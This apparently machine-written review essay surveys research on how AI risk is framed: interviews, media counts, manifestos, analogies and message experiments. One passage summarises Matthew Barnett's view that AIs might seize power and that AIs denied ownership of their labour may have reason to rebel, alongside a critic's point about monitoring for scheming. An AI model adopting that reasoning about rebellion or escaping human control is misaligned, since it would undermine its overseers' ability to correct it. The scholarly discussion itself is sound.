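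The researchers used a program that gives each word a position in a space of many dimensions, so that words with similar uses lie close together. The program picked out clusters of words, and the researchers labelled some of them. They gave the label Existential Risk to a cluster whose nearest words included "destroy", "singularity" and "wipe out", and the label Bias to one with "discrimination", "racial" and "stereotypes". Other clusters concerned computer chips, cancer, job replacement and European law.

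These are closer to topics than to frames in Entman's sense, since the words around Bias name a problem but give no cause or remedy. Anthis and colleagues call them "atomic frames", building blocks that speakers combine. An entrepreneur may link chips to a new industrial revolution, while a critic may link them to fears about uncontrolled AI or environmental damage.

To find out how people combine them, the researchers interviewed 44 AI professionals. They held 30 interviews in 2021 and 27 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and 13 people took part both times. Most interviewees were managers, data scientists, researchers or engineers. Half lived in the United States, and about three-quarters were men. One researcher coded all the transcripts, so the results depend heavily on that person's judgement.

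### Method, mind and morality

The texts and interviews led Anthis and colleagues to three disputes, which they call method, mind and morality.

The dispute about method is over whether to build AI from the top down, with experts writing the rules, or from the bottom up, with programs learning from data. Developers often improve bottom-up systems by adding more data and computing power. Diana, a manager, complained in 2023 that many predictive models had failed during the COVID-19 pandemic because they relied on correlations and ignored causes. Another interviewee, Darius, thought people would keep building larger systems "whether that's good or bad". Supporters of the bottom-up approach expect it to produce abilities that nobody programmed. Anthis and colleagues suggest that this expectation may lead some people to fear unpredictable systems and others to invest in them.

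The dispute about mind concerns what kind of thing an AI system is, with views ranging from a tool to a coworker or companion. Sergio called talk of AI coworkers "a marketing ploy" and said that AI was still a tool, whereas Raymond described one chatbot as "an early proto-entity". Mark, who worked for a company developing emotional AI, thought that chatbots without empathy were useless. A single scale from tool to coworker is incomplete because a machine's independence and a person's involvement can vary separately. For example, people may supervise a highly independent system constantly or not at all.

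The moral dispute is about how people should use AI, and above all whether to slow or speed up its development. Interviewees who favoured caution mentioned racial bias, environmental damage and the power of large companies. Deepak compared AI to Britain's treatment of the Indian textile industry, in which the British bought cotton cheaply, processed it at home and sold it back to India. He feared that a few companies or countries could now manipulate people as well as economies. Edward regretted that talented people spent their careers helping chatbots resolve customers' problems a few seconds faster. Marco, who worked in AI policy, said in 2021 that self-regulation would not be enough, and in 2023 Rebecca was "very disappointed" that regulators still lagged behind. Although Anthis and colleagues describe this side as favouring caution or even a slowdown, the interviewees they quote from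 it ask for regulation, and none proposes a halt.

Many of those who favoured faster development set moral questions aside. Richard said he already had his ethics covered. Sergio said he stopped paying attention when he heard "catastrophic" or anything else that sounded too alarming. Some made a moral case, usually by presenting AI as a cure for harm that people cause. Raymond hoped it might pull humanity out of its "current downward spiral", and Richard thought the most ethical thing people could do was to perpetuate intelligent, sentient life.

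Interviewees who engaged with the moral question tended to stress either benefits or risks rather than both. We can't tell from the interviews whether their thinking was equally one-sided, since people may simplify their views for an interviewer.

Raymond also connected the dispute about mind with the dispute about morality. He wanted an AI smart enough to refuse a malicious user, whom a mere tool would obey, so he thought a system with more of a mind of its own would be safer. Someone who fears losing control of AI could conclude the opposite, because a system that can refuse a criminal might also refuse its operators.

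### Why people reach for a frame

Anthis and colleagues found that interviewees used frames to cope with four difficulties: keeping up with the pace of change, explaining AI to other people, deciding who is responsible for its effects, and making trade-offs.

Marco joked in 2023 that he had trouble "thinking beyond the weekend", and Diana said skills could go out of date overnight. Younger interviewees also noticed the pace but were more excited by it. People explained their work in familiar terms. Meera told her family she sold data, and Deepak told his that he did something like software engineering, because many of his uncles worked in software.

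Interviewees found it harder to say who was responsible for AI systems. Simon described the systems as "bits on bits on bits on bits", with nobody accountable for the whole. Interviewees most often blamed the data, although Manish objected that developers could not just blindly blame the data. Paul had served on a large international organisation's AI ethics committee, which broke up without agreeing on any standard. He blamed this partly on members' frustration that they could not make AI a moral agent.

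When the interviewer asked about trade-offs, some people denied there were any. Davood saw no conflict between ethics and profit, because he thought nobody would use a model they did not trust. Melissa rejected the interviewer's word "sacrifice" and talked instead about which problems were most urgent.

A frame may catch on because it is convenient for someone. For instance, the idea that technology is neutral relieves developers of blame, whether or not it is true.

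Simplifying a message can also change its effect. Anthis and colleagues imagine a campaigner who warns that superintelligence is coming and that governments must therefore regulate the industry strictly. Investors may remember only that superintelligence is coming, and put their money into it. Their real example is a 2023 post in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start the company. This shows that a warning can attract the people it was meant to deter, but one example can't show how often. Anthis and colleagues make no strong causal claims, and they note that all their material is in English and that people who volunteer for an interview through LinkedIn may differ from other AI professionals.

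### Counting risks

Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues examined the amount and tone of news about AI, and in 2024 they proposed four narratives about its risks. According to the University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024), the existential risk narrative is that future systems could escape human control, with potentially catastrophic results. The effective accelerationist narrative is that AI should be developed rapidly because its benefits outweigh minimal risks. The narrative of immediate societal risks focuses on current threats such as deepfakes. The fourth is called "balanced risks". According to a summary by the Hertie School, where one of the researchers works, they think dominant narratives can skew policy agendas and research priorities. They called for empirical research into these effects.

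For *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), coders sorted Swedish articles about AI by whether the core argument concerned long-term risk, short-term risk or no risk. Most articles made no core argument about risk. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, articles about short-term risks increased most, and those about long-term risks rose more modestly. An article in the no-risk group could still have a strong frame. One argued that Sweden needed to invest in a data-driven economy to avoid falling behind other countries, which a coder looking for national rivalry frames would have counted as one.

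The discussion also changed on LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded and that has long been a centre of debate about existential risk. Researchers there distinguished "abstract" risks, such as a future superintelligence that kills everyone in pursuit of some other goal, from "tangible" ones, such as criminals using existing systems to write malware. They wrote 32 example sentences for each kind of risk and used a program to classify 884 posts by their similarity to these sentences. In a sample of 40 posts, the program's classifications matched those of human coders in 85 per cent of cases.

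The program classed 28.5 per cent of posts as being about tangible risks in the year before ChatGPT's release and 39.5 per cent in the year after. Abstract risks remained the more common subject. The timing suggests that ChatGPT contributed to the change, but GPT-4 also came out during that second year, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. The coders found that many posts mixed the two kinds of risk.

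The Swedish and LessWrong results look similar but are based on different categories. "Tangible" risk on LessWrong mainly meant deliberate misuse, so an article about biased hiring software might count as short-term risk under the Swedish categories but fit neither LessWrong category.

None of these counts shows which frame persuades people. Writers may repeat a phrase because it is convenient or because they want to attack it. "Stochastic parrot" is a critical name for a language model, suggesting that it repeats words without understanding them. A count of the phrase will include people who reject the description as well as those who accept it. Public opinion can also affect how often a frame appears, since an editor who thinks readers are worried about their jobs has a reason to print more about jobs. A rare frame may still be powerful, since strength usually mattered more than repetition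 in Chong and Druckman's experiments, but finding out requires testing it on an audience.

### Three manifestos

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, closely read one text from each of three camps: *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded; Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. They compared how each text describes the future, society, the role of science and technology, and how much people still have the power to change.

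| Text | Future to avoid | Who should act | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | superintelligent AI disempowers or kills humanity | governments, acting together | a global "off switch" for development |
| Andreessen | fear and regulation cause stagnation | entrepreneurs in free markets | faster development with little regulation |
| DAIR | AI entrenches existing inequality | the communities that AI affects | shared control of research, and refusal to build harmful systems |

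Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three present the future as fixed unless people adopt the proposed remedy, and that this narrows the policies governments consider. They see similar assumptions in existing rules. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems into risk categories in advance, although a system in a low-risk category might do harm in an unexpected setting. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a threshold of 10^26 computing operations. In their view, that threshold is based on the assumption that more computing power means more danger. They would prefer regulators to monitor systems continuously and adjust the categories as problems appear.

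The comparison describes the three texts well but is weak evidence about governments. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers, and a regulator might choose a computing threshold simply because it is easy to measure. Their charge of determinism is also debatable. Someone who says things will go badly unless people act is not claiming the future is fixed, and most arguments for a new policy have this form.

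### Fifty-five analogies

In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas lists 55 analogies from expert, political and public debate and divides them into five groups. He uses "analogy" broadly, so the list includes plain terms such as "software" as well as "alien" and "the new electricity". He did not count how often people use each one and does not claim the list is complete.

| Group | Question | Examples |
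|---|---|---|
| Essence | What is AI? | software, black box, brain, alien |
| Operation | How does it work? | agent, evolutionary process, pattern-matcher |
| Relation | How do people relate to it? | tool, animal, slave |
| Function | How can people use it? | weapon, companion, substitute for labour |
| Impact | What side effects does it have? | pollutant, revolutionary technology, driver of existential risk |

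Analogies from different groups can be compatible. A person can consistently think of an AI system as a pattern-matcher, a tool and a weapon. But each comparison makes some rules seem natural and draws attention away from some problems.

Lawmakers who think of AI as a tool will ask whether it works reliably and who used it. They may want to punish people who misuse it and hold manufacturers responsible for defects, as they would with a power saw. Edward took a similar view when he said that the same methods could track dissidents or monitor whales, and had no moral component of their own. Comparing AI to a tool leaves out the designers' choices about what a system will do by default. The comparison also fits poorly when a system takes a long series of steps that no person chose individually.

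If lawmakers think of AI as an agent, they will be more interested in its goals and in what it does when nobody is watching. The natural rules, like those for employees, would limit its authority, require supervision and establish who answers for its mistakes. But saying "the AI decided" may distract people from the company that trained and released it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that even an ordinary verb can encourage people to see AI as an agent, since "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents the program as an intentional speaker. They use "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence while people set its objectives and limits. Using that term, a lawmaker could require supervision without assuming that the system has intentions or moral responsibility.

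The weapon analogy makes licences, export controls and treaties seem appropriate. It draws attention away from the many peaceful uses of the same system, and from accidents, because people usually think of a weapon as something one side uses against another. The choice of comparison matters even for AI that is part of a weapon. Maas notes that lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals in combat, with very different consequences under the laws of war. He also cites research suggesting that an emphasis on gruesome injuries helped campaigns against blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines but did less for the campaign against "killer robots".

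People who want regulators to approve AI systems before release sometimes compare them to medicines. A company would have to show through trials that its system was safe and effective enough to sell. Maas's 55 analogies don't include medicine; the closest is AI as a product under safety rules. He warns that product rules can miss dangers that arise during development, as well as violations of rights that don't look like injuries to consumers. The medicine analogy partly addresses the first problem, because drug companies generally need permission before they test a new drug on people. But a medicine has a stated use, a dose and a group of patients, while people use a general-purpose AI system for many things that nobody has tested.

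### From a comparison to an institution

One of Maas's cases is the word "cyberspace". For more than a decade, the US military treated the internet and related systems as a domain of conflict, alongside land, sea, air and space. If the internet is a place where wars happen, defending it is a job for the armed forces. According to Maas, this way of thinking expanded the military's role in cybersecurity, supported the creation of US Cyber Command and influenced how lawyers applied international law to cyber operations. If officials had thought of insecure computers as a public health problem, they might have given more of the work to civilian agencies. It is hard to say how much the word itself contributed, because attacks by foreign states would have given the military a reason to act anyway.

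An analogy can have a more direct effect in court. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's maker may share some of that protection if judges treat the chatbot as a kind of search engine, but may be liable for its output if they decide it creates its own content. Maas thinks the second reading would make many chatbots much less profitable, because they tend to invent facts.

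### Looking for frames that are absent

Maas advises people who use a metaphor to ask which others they could have chosen. *Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) offers a checklist that could help. Stone sorted the 685 metaphors in MetaNet, a metaphor database, into common themes and refined these using 82 studies of metaphor in political language. The resulting 49 frames include 22 main frames, such as War, Machine, and Food and Cooking, and 27 variants, such as Quest, which is a variant of Journey.

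An analyst can mark every figurative expression in a text, assign each to a frame and see which frames are missing. Suppose a minister's speech on AI contains 12 expressions from the War frame, 8 from Machine and none from Ecosystem or Family. The minister may have talked a lot about defeating rivals and adjusting controls, but little about how a change in one part of the economy affects the others, or what companies owe to people who depend on them. The analyst can check whether the minister raised those subjects in plain language or left them out.

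An empty category means little on its own, because nobody will use all 49 frames in one speech. It is more informative if the minister's opponents often use the missing frame, or if the minister uses it when talking about other technologies. The coding is also uncertain, because Stone works through only War and Journey in detail and leaves future research to check whether different people would code a text the same way.

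The checklist also covers only figurative language. It would not reveal that negotiation was the missing option in Entman's Gulf War example, because the word is literal. To find such an omission, an analyst would have to list the possible policies and check which ones nobody was proposing.

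## What happens when people read different accounts of AI risk?

Critics often argue that warnings about existential risk distract people from harm that AI is already doing. A 2023 editorial in Nature took this view and dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" as unconstructive, as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial. These critics argue that warnings about extinction attract attention at the expense of present harms, such as biased decisions and misinformation, and that governments and companies then do less about those harms. Some add that this suits technology companies, presumably because a speculative danger is easier for them to handle than complaints about products already on sale.

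### Do warnings of extinction crowd out present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the second step in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first experiment, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, included 4,800 Americans. The researchers randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

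In the first study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the second, they rated how likely each kind was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In the third, they gave all three ratings.

The existential headlines made people take existential risk more seriously, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate risks, ratings of those risks should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed among people who read these headlines.

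| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Change | P value | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | first | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | third | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | third | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | second | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | third | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | second | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
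| Impact (1 to 10) | third | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its P value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would probably look significant even if the headlines did nothing, so Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the P values upwards.

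Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one of those is significant after the adjustment. The seventh, the second study's rating of impact, fell by 0.42 points and narrowly missed significance. This drop is the only sign of distraction, and it did not recur in the third study.

A null result can rule out large effects but not small ones. The reported figures imply that the third study's estimate for impact has a margin of error of about 0.29 points either way. That makes it compatible with a fall of up to about 0.18 points, but not with one of 0.42. If the two studies are given equal weight, the average fall is about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, and the margin of error includes zero. The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people much less worried about present harms, and weaker evidence that they have no such effect.

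The rating scales also make distraction hard to detect, because someone can give both biased software and extinction a 9. A minister with room for only one AI bill this year has to choose between them. The researchers asked for rankings in the first two studies, which come closer to such a choice, but they based their conclusion about distraction on the separate ratings.

Participants rated existential risks well below immediate ones for capability and likelihood, but about equal for impact. The likelihood question covered only the next ten years, so someone who expected a catastrophe in 2050 could truthfully give it a low rating. The equal impact ratings are also odd, since a catastrophe for humanity would have more impact than biased software. Participants may have rated both near the top of the scale, which left them no room to show the difference.

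*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on LessWrong, welcomed the finding as proof that the distraction claim was false. It objected to a post in which Hoes had called existential risk "sci-fi doom", but took the phrase as a reason to find the result more credible, since any bias she had would have favoured the opposite result. Gilardi's conclusion in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* was milder. He argued that people need to understand both kinds of risk and that the debate shouldn't be "either-or".

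### Distraction in institutions

The distraction claim is often about newspapers, research funders and governments, which could neglect present harms even if no reader became less worried about them. Freire and colleagues make this point about the Zurich experiments, which they take as evidence against distraction in individuals but not in funding, expertise or regulatory attention. They also cite Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

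*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers whether, as the political version of the argument claims, talk of existential risk has caused politicians to focus on the future, and whether such a focus could draw attention away from present harms. Citing a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, it finds the argument largely unsupported, because attention to immediate concerns has not decreased and has sometimes grown alongside discussion of existential risk. The count of Swedish newspaper articles is consistent with this, since articles about short-term risks increased most after the release of ChatGPT.

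However, the growth in attention to both subjects doesn't settle whether one distracts from the other. ChatGPT gave journalists and officials a reason to discuss every kind of AI risk, and attention to bias might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar institutions that had heard different amounts about existential risk, or track particular budgets and staff. The people who make the distraction claim have not shown that talk of existential risk leads institutions to neglect present harms, and experiments on the public can't rule this out.

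### Which messages do people find compelling?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared 18 short messages to learn which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested the messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

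The study used maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, and in each one they picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Because they had to choose, they could not call every message compelling. In the simplest way of scoring the answers, a message that people pick as most compelling 40 times and least compelling 15 times in 100 appearances gets +25. A score of zero means that people picked it as most compelling as often as least compelling.

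Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Messages about existential risk scored lowest. They ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about children had the most consistent scores.

The scores only compare the 18 messages with each other, so they don't show how strongly any one message affected people. Every group received a message, so the test can't show whether any of them made people more willing to act than they already were. The researchers also didn't record whether anyone acted. Participants were in effect predicting what would motivate them, and people can misjudge this, as the crime experiments suggested.

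The focus groups are another reason to be cautious about the winning theme. People cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected politics with the risk to their own job. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position.

Each theme was also tested with only three messages, a small sample of what could be said about it. The average for mental health was low largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that had made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme would have scored about zero. Different messages about existential risk might also have done better, though probably not well enough to overtake jobs.

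Trippenbach and colleagues had a practical interest in the result. Two of the four researchers worked at the Seismic Foundation, which had already studied which parts of the public would be easiest to mobilise over AI. Before presenting their test, they argue that regulation needs public pressure and that warnings of extinction put people off. They also think the existential danger is real and hope that action on everyday harms will lead to rules that reduce it too, so their interest doesn't mean they wanted the message about existential risk to fail. But they chose the messages and already expected the result, so a repeat by researchers with no stake in a campaign would be valuable.

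They say the score was low because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for these explanations in the case of AI. The lack of a personal connection is a more plausible explanation than avoidance of death, which fits their own results poorly. The theme of weapons of mass destruction also reminds people of death, yet it scored better, and focus group members who talked about children repeatedly brought up teenagers who had killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots.

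### Articles about benefits and risks

In 2021 a team that included Brewer and Wilson reported an experiment comparing a positive sentence about AI with a negative one. One group read that, according to some people, AI could make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Another read that it brought many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 59 per cent in the first group and 55 per cent in the second, compared with 58 per cent among people who read neither sentence. Pictures of virtual assistants, robots or menacing machines from films did not affect support by themselves, but they changed the effect of the sentences.

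A larger American experiment in May 2024 used mock news articles of just over 400 words. One article promised more accurate diagnoses, safer streets, more efficient work and lessons tailored to each pupil. The other covered the same subjects but warned of errors, surveillance, job losses and pupils who never learn to write. After exclusions, 829 people had read the positive article, 877 had read the negative one, and a control group of 1,330 had read only a one-sentence definition of AI.

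On seven-point scales, the positive article raised people's expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life by 0.40 points, and the negative one lowered them by 0.80. Support for further development rose by 0.24 points after the positive article and fell by 0.67 after the negative one. The negative article also made people rate federal regulation 0.21 points more important. It raised by 0.31 points their agreement that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications, and it slightly reduced their confidence in science generally. The positive article had no significant effect on these last three answers.

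These are large effects for a few minutes' reading, but the test made them easy to find. The first set of questions closely matched the subjects of the articles, so someone who had just read that AI would harm education then had to rate its effect on education. The researchers also removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so this filter didn't apply to them, and the groups that remained after filtering may have contained a larger share of careful people. Nobody read both articles, and the smaller effects found when frames compete suggest that people who did would have changed their views less.

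In an experiment with 862 people in Germany, those who read an article stressing progress trusted AI more than those who read one stressing risk. When another 868 people in Germany talked to a chatbot instead, the emphasis affected their opinions only indirectly, by reducing fear.

### A politician's statement in three countries

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran the largest of these experiments, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. In October and early November 2024, they showed participants one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or no statement. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect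 workers. In the third, the politician said the future was uncertain and promised to do both. Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing, but they could reread it.

Among the 3,304 people who read no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic statement's effect, a rise from 64 to about 71 per cent, is equivalent to a Cohen's d of roughly 0.2.

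The statements had a larger effect on the reasons people gave. When participants had to argue for or against intervention, the share who mentioned job losses was 12.1 percentage points higher after the pessimistic statement. The optimistic one increased the use of pro-market arguments by 8.3 points. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution. The results for regulation and education pointed the same way but were weaker.

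Participants could then say whether they would sign an optimistic, a pessimistic or a balanced petition on the website Change.org. Among those who had read no statement, 45 per cent were willing to sign one of the three. The optimistic statement reduced this by 3.0 percentage points and the balanced one by 3.5. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect, so the paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is too broad. Only about 3 per cent of participants went on to sign a petition, and the researchers could not connect those signatures with the statements people had read.

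The statements mostly moved people away from their earlier opinions. Only people who had been pessimistic became less keen on intervention after the optimistic statement, and most of the rise in concern about jobs came from people who had been optimistic. In the Swiss immigration referendum, by contrast, frames pushed voters further towards their own party's position. The results probably differ because the main parties had not yet taken strong positions on AI in 2024, so participants had no party line to follow.

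About two months later, Battiston and colleagues resurveyed 2,991 people and found no remaining difference between the groups in their demand for intervention or support for any particular policy. This agrees with the earlier finding that framing effects fade. But if those people were split evenly among the four groups, a comparison between two groups would have a margin of error of about 5 points, so half of the original 6.7-point effect could have remained undetected. Between the two surveys, Donald Trump won the American presidency and the German government collapsed, which may also have changed people's opinions.

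Support for intervention was high before anyone read a statement, and other surveys have found similar support. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, many of them in five Republican-leaning states, and found that most supported strong measures to regulate AI. Supporting regulation doesn't mean people treat AI as a priority. In the Seismic Foundation's survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A message that persuades more people to support regulation therefore adds to an existing majority, but may not make them care more about AI.

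### Frames or information?

None of these experiments gave every group the same facts, so none isolates the effect of a frame. The headlines in the Zurich experiments reported different dangers, and the news articles made opposite claims about the same subjects. Battiston's politicians differed in their forecasts and their promises, so a participant who wanted more intervention after reading the pessimistic statement might have accepted the forecast, liked the policy or been thinking about jobs. In terms of the weighted sum, all three designs can change both values and weights. Ratings of capability and likelihood are beliefs, so the main effect that Hoes and Gilardi found is closer to persuasion than to a change of emphasis.

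Brewer and Wilson and their colleagues used single sentences that contained hardly any information, so their test came closest to isolating the effect of emphasis. It also produced some of the smallest effects, 1 and 3 percentage points. This would fit with information changing opinions more than emphasis does, but the experiments differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be strong evidence.

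Some researchers openly vary the information people receive. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about scientific consensus increased support for AI. In a 2025 experiment on AI's environmental impact, researchers divided 2,142 Americans into a control group and four groups that received positive or negative information from either a scientist or a journalist. Unlike the experiments with headlines and articles, this design lets researchers separate the effect of the message from that of the messenger.

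Even a definition can change how people think about AI. In a pilot survey for the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), 250 people answered questions about AI before and after reading one of five definitions. All five described AI as a way of finding patterns in large amounts of data. About a fifth of the participants said their understanding had changed, and their answers became more accurate on average. One of the two most effective definitions added that AI lacks human awareness or consciousness. Since everyone read a definition, some of the improvement could have come from answering the same questions twice. The institute also tried out comparisons with an amplifier, steroids and a rigged game in interviews, then tested messages about bias in AI on 7,867 American adults.

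### Where the results seem to conflict

| Study | What people read | What researchers measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | headlines about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits | ratings of each kind of risk | existential headlines raised belief in AI's capability to cause catastrophe; no consistent fall in concern about immediate harms |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 18 messages, four at a time | choice of most and least compelling | jobs and children highest, existential risk lowest |
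| Brewer and Wilson | one sentence about progress or danger | support for developing AI | 59% after progress, 55% after danger, 58% after neither |
| News-article experiment, May 2024 | article about benefits or risks | attitudes on seven-point scales | support for development up 0.24 or down 0.67; regulation more important only after the risk article |
| Battiston and colleagues | politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement | demand for intervention; willingness to sign a petition | intervention down 2.6, up 6.7 or up 4.0 points; no increase in willingness to sign |

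Warnings of existential risk had a clear effect in the Zurich experiments but came last in the American message test. These results are compatible because the experiments measured what people believe, while the message test measured what they find compelling. A reader may come to think a catastrophe is more likely and still find a message about her children's safety a stronger reason to write to her representative. Both studies also found that people were more concerned about jobs and other familiar problems than about extinction.

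The optimistic politician reduced demand for intervention by 2.6 points, equivalent to a d of about 0.07, but the positive news article didn't detectably make people think regulation less important. This is probably because the news-article experiment had a margin of error of about 0.09 for that comparison, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as the politician's.

The message test and the petition experiment are harder to reconcile. Jobs were the most compelling theme in the message test, yet a pessimistic statement that was largely about jobs did not make people significantly more willing to sign a petition. The petition experiment included a group that had read nothing, and nearly half of that group was already willing to sign. The message test had no such group, so the messages about jobs may have been more compelling than the others without making anyone readier to act.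 The texts also differed, and a politician's promises may put off some people who would respond to a plain warning about their work.

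## What makes a plan seem realistic, extreme or normal?

Someone can accept a warning about AI and still dismiss every plan for dealing with the risk as unrealistic. The experiments on AI messages mostly measured beliefs about risk and support for intervention in general, so they explain little about why people take one plan seriously and not another. Most of the relevant evidence comes from research on other subjects, including shopping, organ donation and climate protest, and may not apply to AI.

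### How people define the problem

People look for plans that address the problem as they understand it. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting and economics, compared three ways of understanding the dangers of advanced AI, including that AI systems might seize power.

| The danger | Plans that fit it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research loses a race against AI capabilities | more safety research, slower growth in capabilities | gradual change with no finish line |
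| Rogue AIs stage a coup against humans | give AIs the right values, keep them under control | conflicts with people and AIs on both sides |
| Poor institutions cannot manage a world run largely by AIs | clear and adaptable laws, better incentives | the inner workings of particular systems |

Barnett prefers the third. He expects AI systems to eventually run much of the economy and government, and thinks people should prepare for that change instead of trying to control every system forever. This adds some unfamiliar plans to the list, such as a law letting AIs own their labour. He suggests that AIs without that right may have a reason to rebel, and that granting it could reduce the danger, though it might slow economic growth. A person who imagines a war between humans and machines would be more likely to see such a law as surrender than as a safety measure.

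The institutional frame can also lead people to overlook plans. One critic told Barnett that engineers will need ways to monitor AI systems and detect scheming no matter how good the laws are. Barnett accepts that the two approaches are compatible, but money and attention are limited. Which approach should get more depends partly on whether highly capable systems would have to respect human institutions. If they could safely ignore courts and contracts, their values would matter more than the law.

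The evidence that a definition steers people towards a remedy is mostly historical. Anthis and colleagues describe a study of the recycling industry in the decades after the Second World War. At the time, "resource recovery" covered both recycling and burning rubbish, which obscured the advantages of recycling. Supporters of recycling began to speak of "resource recovery and recycling", and their industry expanded rapidly, though other changes may have contributed. The effect looks weaker in experiments, where describing crime as a virus instead of a beast moved few people, if any, from favouring policing to favouring social reform.

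### Which course counts as the default

People also tend to favour what they see as the existing state of affairs. The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named this tendency status quo bias in 1988. When they asked people how they would invest an inheritance, an investment was more popular if the inheritance already included it than if the money came as cash.

In a 2003 study, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people whether they would be organ donors. Of those who had to opt in, 42 per cent agreed to donate. Of those who counted as donors unless they opted out, 82 per cent remained donors. Of those who had to choose without a default, 79 per cent agreed to donate.

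Loss aversion is one explanation for why people prefer the status quo, since people who start from the present state feel the drawbacks of a change more than its advantages. Keeping a default can also be sensible, because change takes effort and people may read the default as a recommendation.

In arguments about AI, people demand little justification for the course they treat as the default. Someone who proposes a halt has to show that governments could enforce it and that it would do more good than harm. As long as people treat continued development as the default, a company that trains a larger model doesn't have to show anything comparable. If they instead applied the rule for new medicines, whose makers must show that they are safe and effective before selling them, the company would have to make its case before training the model, and nobody would need to propose a halt.

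However, supporters of a halt and supporters of continued development can each call their own plan the normal one. A halt would preserve today's technology, while continued development would preserve today's rate of progress. We can't tell from research on status quo bias which of these people will accept as the status quo.

### The options on either side

The same plan can look moderate or extreme depending on the alternatives. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, asked 372 students to choose among products such as televisions, calculators and mouthwash. He predicted a compromise effect, in which a product becomes more popular when it is the middle option. Across 11 comparisons, a product's share was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle, and nine of the differences were statistically significant.

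The extreme option had this effect even when nobody could choose it. Simonson offered students one calculator battery that lasted 12 hours and had a 2 per cent chance of corroding, and another that lasted 14 hours and had a 4 per cent chance. When he also described a 10-hour battery that never corroded but was unavailable, 66 per cent chose the 12-hour battery. When the unavailable battery instead lasted 16 hours and had a 6 per cent chance of corroding, only 40 per cent chose the 12-hour battery.

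Simonson thought the effect occurred because people who are unsure what they want choose the option they can most easily justify. He therefore expected it to be stronger among students who might have to defend their choices in class. A pilot study with 147 students supported this, but the study with 372 found hardly any difference.

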